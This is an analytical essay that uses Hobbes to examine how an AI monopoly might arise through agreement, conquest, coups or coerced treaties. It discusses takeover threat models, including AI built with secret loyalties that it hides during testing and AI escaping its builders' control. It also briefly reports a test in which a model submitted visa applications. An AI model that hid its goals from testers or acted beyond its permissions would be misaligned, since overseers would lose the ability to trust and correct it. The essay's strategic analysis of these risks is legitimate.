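A project without a sovereign could still hold an AI monopoly, because its members would have closed their separate programmes and only the project could build the most capable systems. It is less clear whether the project could stop outsiders from building them. Countries that refrained from large training runs and from attacks on members would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, while those that refused would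 lose all AI-related trade. These terms might persuade most countries, but one with its own chips and researchers, such as China, could decide to continue its own programme.

In that case the project would be the largest developer in a race, not yet a monopoly. It might then use its larger training runs to get so far ahead that it could force China to stop. The resulting monopoly would have come about by agreement among the nine founders, but by conquest from China's point of view.

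### A United Nations project, and a design without a monopoly

A project under the United Nations would have fewer outsiders to stop. Forethought thinks it would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible. It would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and it could be blocked in the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom each have a veto. Under Intelsat for AGI, only the United States could block a major decision on its own. With five states able to do so, a UN project would have the members that a monopoly needs but might be unable to decide anything important, and in Hobbes's terms it would remain a concord.

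Nick Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to spread control over AGI without a joint project. AGI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including the host country's rivals. The host would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them or single them out for punishing taxes. Foreign shareholders would get profits and votes, which would give them somewhat less reason to race. Bostrom argues that property law is old and well tested, while a new treaty organisation would have to work under enormous strain from the start. He also points out that the present system roughly resembles his model.

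If several companies operate this way, none of them closes and they have no common authority, so there is no monopoly. Bostrom also describes a version with a single company. Governments would help it by restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving competition law, and it would buy those competitors. Within one country this comes close to a monopoly, and the owners of the other companies would formally have agreed to sell. Their agreement seems less voluntary if they sold because the government had cut off their chips. Bostrom accepts that a foreign state like China might keep its own project going even if it had bought many shares.

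### Companies that merge

Two companies can form a real unity more easily than two states, because they get one board and the courts of their country will enforce the deal. But a merger gives them no power over a third company. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes treats a trading company's monopoly as something the sovereign grants. A merged AI company would also need a government to ban its rivals, unless it became strong enough to stop them itself.

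In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a public promise that could have led to a merger of this kind, or something like it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

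This promise meets the first part of the definition, since OpenAI could have carried on alone, and most of the third, since it would have stopped competing. It doesn't meet the second, because a company can assist a project without accepting its authority. It doesn't meet the fourth at all, because if OpenAI had joined one rival, all the others could have continued.

OpenAI would also have judged for itself whether another project was close enough to AGI and had good enough values, and no other company had promised anything in return. Hobbes holds in chapter 14 that a bare promise to give something in the future for nothing creates no obligation, so on his view OpenAI could have changed its mind without breaking a covenant. The pledge might still have had some force, since employees and the public could have embarrassed a company that ignored it. But embarrassment is a weak sanction against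 a company that thinks it is about to lose an extremely important race.

As Euronews (2026) noted, the pledge is missing from the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause or shared research, after which each company would return to its own work. Altman also writes that it would be much better for people in general to hold power over superintelligence than for a handful of companies to hold it, which is an argument against both merger and conquest.

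It isn't clear whether the old promise still stands. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in late June 2026, with the pledge in it, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise. But its chief executive did not mention the charter when he restated the company's principles.

### The agreements of late 2026

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint organisation before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Companies that pace themselves still have their own models and plans, and if they all slowed down together,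 the order of the race might not change.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they went ahead without it after a draft White House order on the subject stalled.

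This is the closest of the year's agreements to a common authority, but it still falls far short of one. The founders would follow shared standards while continuing to build competing models. They had not said what the body could do to a member that broke the rules. If it could do nothing, the members would have only a league in Hobbes's sense.

A longer account in Chinese, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the founders had not settled who could join. They didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, although the standards might apply to them later. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors, and Mills reports the same suspicion among critics of the companies' other safety proposals. If they are right, the three companies could end up as a cartel, jointly keeping others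 out while competing with each other. A cartel could shut out small rivals, which would meet some of the fourth part of the definition, but it would not meet the third, because no single authority would control the most capable AI.

Hobbes was suspicious of leagues among subjects, and modern competition law similarly restricts what rival companies may agree with one another. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats without breaking that law. Mills describes the exemption as narrow. Companies that wanted to merge their whole AGI programmes would need a far broader one, so a monopoly by agreement among American companies would probably also need their government's consent.

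On 30 November, OpenAI went beyond shared standards and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, as summarized in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits would restrict what every company may build without determining which companies may build it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists competition among the things that help prevent a concentration of power. Like a ban, the limits would need an enforcer, which would become a monopolist only if it also took over building the AI.

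On the same day, the British Prime Minister's Office published a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Governments would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check them, and that AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. Even if both did, the compact would be a concord between states that each kept their own AI programmes and companies.

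Bills in the United States Congress would provide the enforcement that these agreements lack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. American companies couldn't ignore such a regulator, but it would have no authority over a laboratory in China. It also wouldn't build AI itself. The companies would all go on developing new models, and one could still pull far ahead of the rest.

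## Monopoly by conquest: one developer outstrips the rest

To gain an AI monopoly by conquest, as the winner does in scenario B, a developer needs a lead so large that its rivals can neither catch up nor fight back. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, by which he meant technological and other advantages big enough to take over the world. With a smaller lead, a developer can stay ahead for years without being able to stop anyone else.

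Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would have such an advantage, and thought the answer depended largely on how long AI took to go from about human level to far beyond it. If it took days, the first project would probably finish before the second had begun that transition, but if it took decades, several projects would probably be making it at the same time.

Strictly speaking, to hold an AI monopoly the winner only has to be able to stop rival AI projects, not overthrow governments. In practice it may be hard to do one without the other, because a government that badly wanted its own AI would defend its project with everything it had.

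### From the first AGI to world rule

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world. The argument has five steps:

1. The people who build AGI can control what it aims at.
2. Someone has to choose those aims, and the most obvious arrangement gives the final say to the project's governing board. The project then controls its AGI and whatever systems it builds later.
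3. A large intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
4. The project is now so far ahead that, unless others check it quickly, it has a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The project therefore decides what happens to the world next.

Step 1 is an assumption. If it is false, the AI might take over instead of the people who built it. Step 2 describes what would happen by default. A project could give its AI a written constitution, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when the constitution was unclear or needed changing.

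Step 3 is very uncertain. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but nobody knows how fast it would be, how long it would last or how much of it one project could manage without outside help. For example, a project whose AI designs a new chip still needs a factory to make it, and the factory's owner has some power over the project until the chips arrive.

Step 4 is uncertain too, because it depends on how the rest of the world reacts. Governments would have a better chance of restraining the project if the explosion took years than if it took weeks. Step 5 mostly follows from step 4, though the winner could still choose to give its power away, for instance by publishing its model weights.

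Someone who gave even odds to steps 1, 3 and 4, each assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a one in eight chance. Those odds are only an illustration, but they show how a person can doubt each of these steps and still have reason to take the conclusion seriously.

### Disabling rivals

The most direct way for a developer to stop its rivals is to disable them, as the winner in scenario B does with sabotage and threats.

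Hobbes would call this conquest only if the losers submitted, because a captive has no obligation to the victor without having promised to obey. Open threats can make a loser submit, for instance when a government agrees to close its project to avoid an attack.

Secret sabotage can't produce a conquest in Hobbes's sense, which requires the defeated to submit. A laboratory whose training runs keep failing for reasons it can't find doesn't know there is anyone to submit to. Its owners might give up and close it, and if the same thing happened everywhere else, the saboteur would have an AI monopoly. That would still be a monopoly by conquest as the term is used here, because one developer had become strong enough to stop the others.

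### Outgrowing them

A developer might also win without attacking anyone. Forethought suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence could automate more than 99% of the economy and claim the resources of space before others got there.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that if AI by 2030 needed no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, one project might run one to ten billion copies of it. Each copy could work around the clock, or about five times as many hours as a person, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. Even the lower figure is more than the number of people who now have jobs. The owner of that workforce could outbid everyone else for chips and energy, and its rivals might close because they could no longer afford to continue.

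At first the winning developer has only a very large market share. It gains an AI monopoly once it could stop a rival that tried to compete again, perhaps because it had bought up the world's chip production for years ahead. Hobbes still wouldn't call this conquest, since nobody has submitted out of fear of death or bonds. But if the countries that fell behind came to rely on the winner to defend them, Hobbes could count that as a silent promise to obey.

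Hobbes's remark about families in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* (Standard Ebooks text) bears on this case. He says a large family outside any state is a little monarchy ruled by the father, but it isn't properly a commonwealth unless it is strong enough that nobody can subdue it "without the hazard of war". When a group is plainly too weak to defend itself, each member may decide whether to run or submit, like a handful of soldiers surprised by an army.

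Hobbes didn't apply his test for families to established states, but it can be extended to them. If one project grew until it could subdue France with no real risk to itself, France would still have its parliament, courts and army, and nobody would have attacked it. By Hobbes's test, though, France would no longer properly be a commonwealth, and each French citizen could make a separate peace with the project. So economic growth alone might dissolve the duties that hold a state together.

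### Seizing a project or a state from within

In the third route, a small group, or even one person, takes over an AI project or a government from within and uses its AI to dominate everyone else.

*AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to run their ministries and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can therefore bring a ruler down by refusing. Hobbes made a similar point in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil war, where he wrote that the power of the mighty rests only on what the people believe.

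Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could remove this limit. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone could build AI with a secret loyalty, which it would hide during testing and pass on to the systems it helped design. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and weapons research. All three require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, when the report appeared, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it.

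The first could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is threatening it. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would follow an illegal order.

A coup in one country doesn't by itself create an AI monopoly, since other countries would still have their own projects. But if that country was far ahead in AI, the people who seized it might come to dominate the rest of the world. Forethought also finds the risk of a coup much higher where only one project is developing the most capable AI. That is a problem for scenario A, because whoever seized the joint project would take over a monopoly created by agreement and face no rival.

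Hobbes would condemn the coup but might still accept the government it produced. The plotters act unjustly because they are subjects breaking their covenant. Once the old ruler can no longer protect people and they submit to the new one, however, they owe the new ruler obedience, and the result is a commonwealth by acquisition. Other countries would owe the plotters nothing until they submitted too.

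In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives two reasons why rebellion is unreasonable even when it succeeds. Nobody can reasonably count on success, and a successful rebel teaches others to rebel against him. AI could weaken both reasons. Someone who commanded an army of loyal machines might reasonably expect to win and have little to fear from imitators.

### A company or a state

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. A company begins with far less military and police power than its country's government. That government can watch the company and take control, or threaten to, if the company starts to look dangerously strong.

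Several events in 2026 support this. In June the United States government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for national security reasons. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government ordered the company to limit foreign access, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the first action of President Trump's AI task force.

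Anthropic also had a long dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on two legal grounds, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

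The courts disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later a court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation and the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

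The August ruling shows that an American company can sometimes resist its government. But Anthropic resisted by going to court, and the courts are part of the state. Hobbes lets subjects sue their sovereign under its own laws, so a company that obeys one order and appeals against another is still a subject. Its government could subdue it without the hazard of war, so by Hobbes's test it isn't close to being a commonwealth.

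To conquer the world, a company would first have to escape its own government's control. It might do so if its AI improved faster than officials could understand what was happening, or if officials preferred to use the company rather than restrain it. Forethought expects governments to step in, which would make the result a conquest by a state, and warns that a project they took over would be hasty and involve no other countries.

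A state has no government above it, so only other states can hold it back. They could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts that chip factories need, and demand a copy of the model weights in exchange for backing down. If the leading state gave in, it would no longer be the only one able to run the model.

A group of states is harder to threaten. It has more military power and fewer enemies, and it could include every country that matters to the chip industry, so Forethought thinks the group is less likely to lose its lead. This means agreement may not prevent conquest, because the project best able to conquer outsiders may be one that its members joined freely.

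### Sabotage before the finish

A state that is losing the race could sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to do this. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals could begin by spying on a project and secretly interfering with its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or its data centres. Data centres are large and fragile, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat is credible and the standoff already exists.

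This resembles the equality in Hobbes's state of nature, since a country with mediocre AI can still cut a power line. As long as it can, the leader has no decisive strategic advantage, however good its models are.

Deterrence of this kind works only if the rivals can tell when to act, and that may be very difficult. A bomb test is visible from abroad, but a project could automate its own research inside buildings that look the same as before. If the rivals wait for clear proof, the project may be able to defend itself by the time they get it. Acting sooner carries the risk that they attack a project that was far from superintelligence and needlessly start a war.

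Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that espionage would give enough warning. That might be right, since AI companies employ thousands of people and have had trouble keeping secrets. But a spy would have to learn what a project was doing and also judge how close it was to success, which even invited experts with unusual access have found hard.

### Who was ahead in late 2026

The best example of such experts' work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

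METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redaction also suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could use what it has learned, which it would have little reason to worry about if none of them could catch up.

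In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, shows why a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because the average of one and three is two. With other reasonable assumptions the figure is nearer two.
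- Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. If the two matter equally, and the company can't run experiments any faster, then tripling the pace requires nine times as much work, and doubling it requires four times as much.
- Each discovery makes the next one harder, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. Cotra adds that if the acceleration were self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. That would be step 3 of Forethought's argument.

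Other evidence points to a slower process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The test covered a single technique, so the result may not generalize. It is also compatible with METR's finding, since AI might speed up people's research enormously while people still supplied the important ideas.

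Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own work in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the research, but people remained involved. But on 29 November the laboratory's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improving AI with the recent jump in the abilities of Google's models, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026). He also said that Google would not give up human supervision completely. The report's finding and his claim can both be true if the automated parts had become more important by November, but together they make it hard to know how much AI was speeding up Google's research.

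Monopoly by conquest depends on whether one developer is accelerating more than the others. If two companies are level today, and one progresses at 1.9 times the old pace while the other continues at the old pace, then after a year the first will be ahead by almost eleven months of progress at the old pace. If both progress at 1.9 times the old pace, they will still be level.

METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. With models from all developers included, it fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). The difference could mean that Anthropic is outpacing other developers, but METR gave two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

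Rankings of released models also don't show one company pulling ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's index in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind them, closer to the top than Google had been since February. If Anthropic had gained eleven months on everyone since the previous autumn, the ranking should have looked very different.

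Companies don't release everything they have, so a large lead could be hidden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR counted recent internal models. The difference is modest, but nobody has published comparable figures for every leading company's unreleased models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. Mantell and Stewart note that on cybersecurity, the best of them scored about as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. Half a year is a short lead at the old pace of progress, but it could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, when the leader might make years' worth of progress in that time.

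None of this evidence shows that any developer had a decisive lead in late 2026. To find one, evaluators would need to compare the unreleased models of all the leading developers repeatedly and see one developer's lead growing each time. They would also need to see that developer relying less on others for chips, electricity and permission. A company that disables its best models after a letter from the government still depends on government permission, however capable its models are.

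The clearest proof of such a monopoly would be a failed attempt to stop the leader, such as an order it could safely ignore or an attack that did no lasting damage. But that proof would come too late to prevent the monopoly, so it is more useful to measure the gap between developers' unreleased models.

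## Agreements signed out of fear

A state whose courts and army are intact could still sign an AI treaty only because it was afraid to refuse. Intelsat for AGI, the joint project of nine founding states, is the most detailed proposal for a monopoly by agreement, and it relies on pressure at nearly every stage.

### The pressures in a voluntary plan

Under Forethought's proposal, countries outside the project that broke its rules would lose their "good standing" and, with it, all AI-related trade. Even countries in good standing might be unable to buy the most advanced chips, since the draft treaty lists the right to buy them as a benefit of membership. Forethought argues for joining mostly by describing what would happen to countries that don't. If the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it, share little in its benefits, and at worst risk "total disempowerment".

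The United States would be under pressure too. Countries essential to chipmaking could refuse to sell it processors or the lithography machines that chip factories need, or supply China instead. Others could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it or start a rival programme. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Forethought accepts that many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they think superintelligence is close. It adds that the plan requires so little of the United States that the threats might not need to be very credible.

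Everyone would then be signing partly out of fear, even though no side had defeated another. Most realistic routes to an AI monopoly probably involve this kind of pressure, so it helps to know when pressure spoils an agreement.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern philosophical work on coercion starts with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes. Roughly, one person coerces another by credibly attaching a bad consequence to some action, so that the other avoids the action partly to escape the consequence. But ordinary offers have the same form. "Your money or your life" is a robbery when a man in an alley says it, but it could be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

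The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, meaning how things would otherwise be. A robbery victim who refuses gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than before, so the travel agent is making an offer.

In hard cases, whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counts the proposal as a threat. Kiener reports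 in *Coercion* that some critics object to letting the recipient's preference settle the matter.

Under Alan Wertheimer's influential alternative, a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Under Wertheimer's test, exclusion from AI trade could be harsh without being coercive, since no state clearly has a right to buy another's chips or use its models. The plan's promise to respect the sovereignty of countries in good standing is more troubling, because a country that gave up its AI programme in return would be getting something every state is already entitled to. Forethought doesn't propose attacking countries that refuse, but if a project close to superintelligence declined to rule out an attack, that would be very like a threat.

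### One contract, three baselines

Whether a state gains by signing depends on the baseline. Suppose a small state values a world without any AI monopoly at 10, membership of a coalition that holds one at 6, and exclusion from that coalition at 2. It signs because membership is worth 4 points more than exclusion, but it is still 4 points worse off than if the coalition had never formed.

Now suppose the state already faces a dangerous race, which it values at 3, and a peaceful world with many developers was never the alternative to the coalition. In this case, signing the same contract improves the state's position by 3 points.

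| Without the coalition | If it signs | If it refuses | Effect of signing | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monopoly: 10 | 6 | 2 | Loses 4 | Threat |
| Dangerous race: 3 | 6 | 2 | Gains 3 | Throffer |
| Worse race: 1 | 6 | 2 | Gains 5 | Offer |

The middle row is what philosophers call a "throffer", because signing makes the state better off than the baseline and refusing makes it worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's method counts throffers as threats. The coalition could turn this one into an offer by treating outsiders well enough that refusing left them no worse off than the race would. But states would then have less incentive to join, and Forethought's plan excludes non-members to strengthen that incentive.

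It is much harder to find out which row a state is in, because nobody can observe the race that would have happened without the coalition, and the coalition's founders have a reason to describe that race as terrible.

The right baseline may also depend on who caused the race. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts work for a pittance. If the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman thinks the right baseline is the life the worker could have had by leaving. The United States and the leading AI companies are doing much of the racing that the coalition would rescue small states from. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the baseline might therefore be closer to 10 than to 3.

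The comparison isn't exact. The employer blocks the boats himself, but American companies aren't racing in order to trap small states, and if they stopped, Chinese companies might continue. The comparison fits better if the coalition uses export controls to keep a state from building its own AI and then offers that state access to the coalition's models.

Hobbes's test depends only on whom the signer fears, so one treaty could create different kinds of commonwealth for different signers. The founders of Intelsat for AGI would mainly fear one another, so for them the project would be a commonwealth by institution. For a small state that joined later because it feared what the project would do to it, the project would be closer to a commonwealth by acquisition. But Hobbes was thinking of fear of death or captivity, so exclusion from trade would count only if it left the state defenceless.

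In the middle row, the state fears both the race and the coalition, and Hobbes has no rule for mixed fears. He didn't need one, because he thought covenants made out of fear were binding whichever fear prompted them. His test helps describe how an authority arose, but the baselines are more useful for deciding whether it wronged anyone.

### The law on coerced treaties

For centuries international law treated agreements signed out of fear as binding, as Hobbes did. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) cites the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who argued that if peace treaties didn't bind the losing side, the winner could be safe only by destroying it completely.

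The law on coerced treaties changed after states outlawed war. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States and the League of Nations refused to recognize gains made by force. In 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland under German threats, and war followed anyway, which weakened the old argument that a coerced treaty at least prevents bloodshed.

The modern rule is Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids any treaty obtained through "the threat or use of force" contrary to the United Nations Charter (FCDO, 1980). Rasmussen explains that the force must be unlawful, so a treaty won in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization can be valid. The force must also have caused the treaty, not merely coincided with it. If both conditions hold, the treaty is void from the start, even if the victim would rather keep it.

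"Force" here means armed force. *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding, 2026) reports that nineteen states proposed adding economic and political pressure but eventually withdrew their amendment. The conference instead adopted the United Nations' non-binding *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which deplores treaties that states have had to conclude under various kinds of pressure.

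In October 2025, the United States announced trade deals with Malaysia and Cambodia. Cambodia promised not to contest certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization, while the United States accepted almost no matching restriction. Ding regards such deals as coercive, but acknowledges that most lawyers think economic pressure falls outside Article 52.

The rule would produce odd results if applied to Intelsat for AGI. The treaty would be void if the United States joined because other countries had unlawfully threatened to bomb its data centres. It would be valid if a small state joined to avoid losing all AI-related trade, even though that state might have had far less choice than the United States.

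A state might also join because it feared an attack from outside the coalition. Just Security discusses a similar problem with a proposed minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine, where the danger to Ukraine came from Russia. It asks whether a country may keep what it gains by taking advantage of an unlawful situation that a third state created. Article 52 doesn't specify who must have used the force. For Hobbes this is an easy case, because people who set up a ruler out of fear of someone other than that ruler have made a commonwealth by institution.

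Even a state that could prove unlawful force might gain little. Under Article 69 it could demand that the other parties restore its old position as far as possible, but it could not recover the years in which its AI programme was closed. It also couldn't take the case to the International Court of Justice under the convention on this ground alone. Article 66 gives it only a conciliation procedure, which it starts by writing to the UN Secretary-General.

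### Companies that a government merges

Article 52 protects states, so it would not help companies whose own government forced them together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might do this under the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took the computing power needed for the largest training runs, companies could do such runs only within the government's project, though they would still belong to their shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that it is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

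The government would be using power it already had over its subjects, and in Hobbes's terms it would need no new covenant. This wouldn't be a conquest by one developer. It also wouldn't be a monopoly by agreement among the companies, even if they all signed contracts, because none of them could have carried on alone.

Philosophers would disagree about whether the government had coerced the companies. Kiener compares a robber who threatens to shoot unless he gets the money with a police officer who threatens to shoot unless a suspect drops a gun. Theories like Wertheimer's, which build morality into the definition of coercion, count only the robber as coercive, while other theories count both. So if the companies had no right to refuse the contracts, Wertheimer would say the government had not coerced them. If a court later decided that the government had exceeded its powers, the companies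 would look more like the robber's victim.

Other countries would not have consented to any of this. If the merged project went on to stop its foreign rivals, they would face a conquest, even if the merger was lawful at home. If the government instead brought the project into a treaty with other states, the result could be a monopoly by agreement among governments, though it began with an order to companies. Anyone who calls a monopoly an agreement therefore needs to say who agreed.

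### Joining the winner

A trailing developer may join the leader because it has already lost. Suppose a company is a year behind, its investors are leaving, and the leader offers it a small stake in exchange for its staff and chips. The leader hasn't threatened it, but the company has almost nothing to bargain with.

The best way to classify an agreement signed out of fear is to ask what would have happened if the company had refused. If it could have stayed in business as a distant second, it made an agreement on poor terms. If the leader could and would have shut it down, this was a conquest despite the contract. Hobbes's test may classify the case differently, because a company can fear the leader without being in danger of a forced shutdown.

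A deal can have poor terms without being coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coercion from exploitation, in which a stronger party uses its position to keep most of the gains from a deal. A leader that did better research and then offered its rival poor terms would at most be exploiting it. If the leader had sabotaged the rival's training runs, the same offer would be coercive, because Zimmerman's baseline would then be the position the rival would have reached without the sabotage.

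Joan McGregor puts less weight on the cause of the weakness. She argues that using greatly superior bargaining power can itself be coercion if the weaker party depends on the stronger one and the stronger one can influence whether the weaker party suffers serious harm. A state that would be left defenceless would meet that condition, though a company that would merely go bankrupt might not.

OpenAI's old pledge to assist a rival was meant to apply earlier than this, when OpenAI might still have had a real chance of winning. A company that gives up at that point concedes much more than one that waits until it is certain to lose.

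### Bargains that are possible only early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some fair bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. It compares them to insurance, where a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract signed before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is four tenfold increases better than losing, so an even chance of winning is worth two tenfold increases, or a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

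As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and there is less to bargain over. In this table the shares are percentages of the 10,000 units:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over | Would both accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% | Yes |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% | Yes |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% | No |
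| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% | No |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. If one side's chance is 99%, a deal is still possible, but it resembles the trailing company's bargain with the leader.

Waiting therefore reduces the expected gains from a deal even if neither side expects to fall behind. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today, and that in a year one of them will have a 90% chance, with each equally likely to be the one ahead. Today the sides can bargain over 98% of the resources, but next year they will be able to bargain over only 60%, whoever is ahead. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the expected gains from a deal never grow with time. A side that was already ahead might still want to hold out for better terms, but its rival could offer it enough to sign now.

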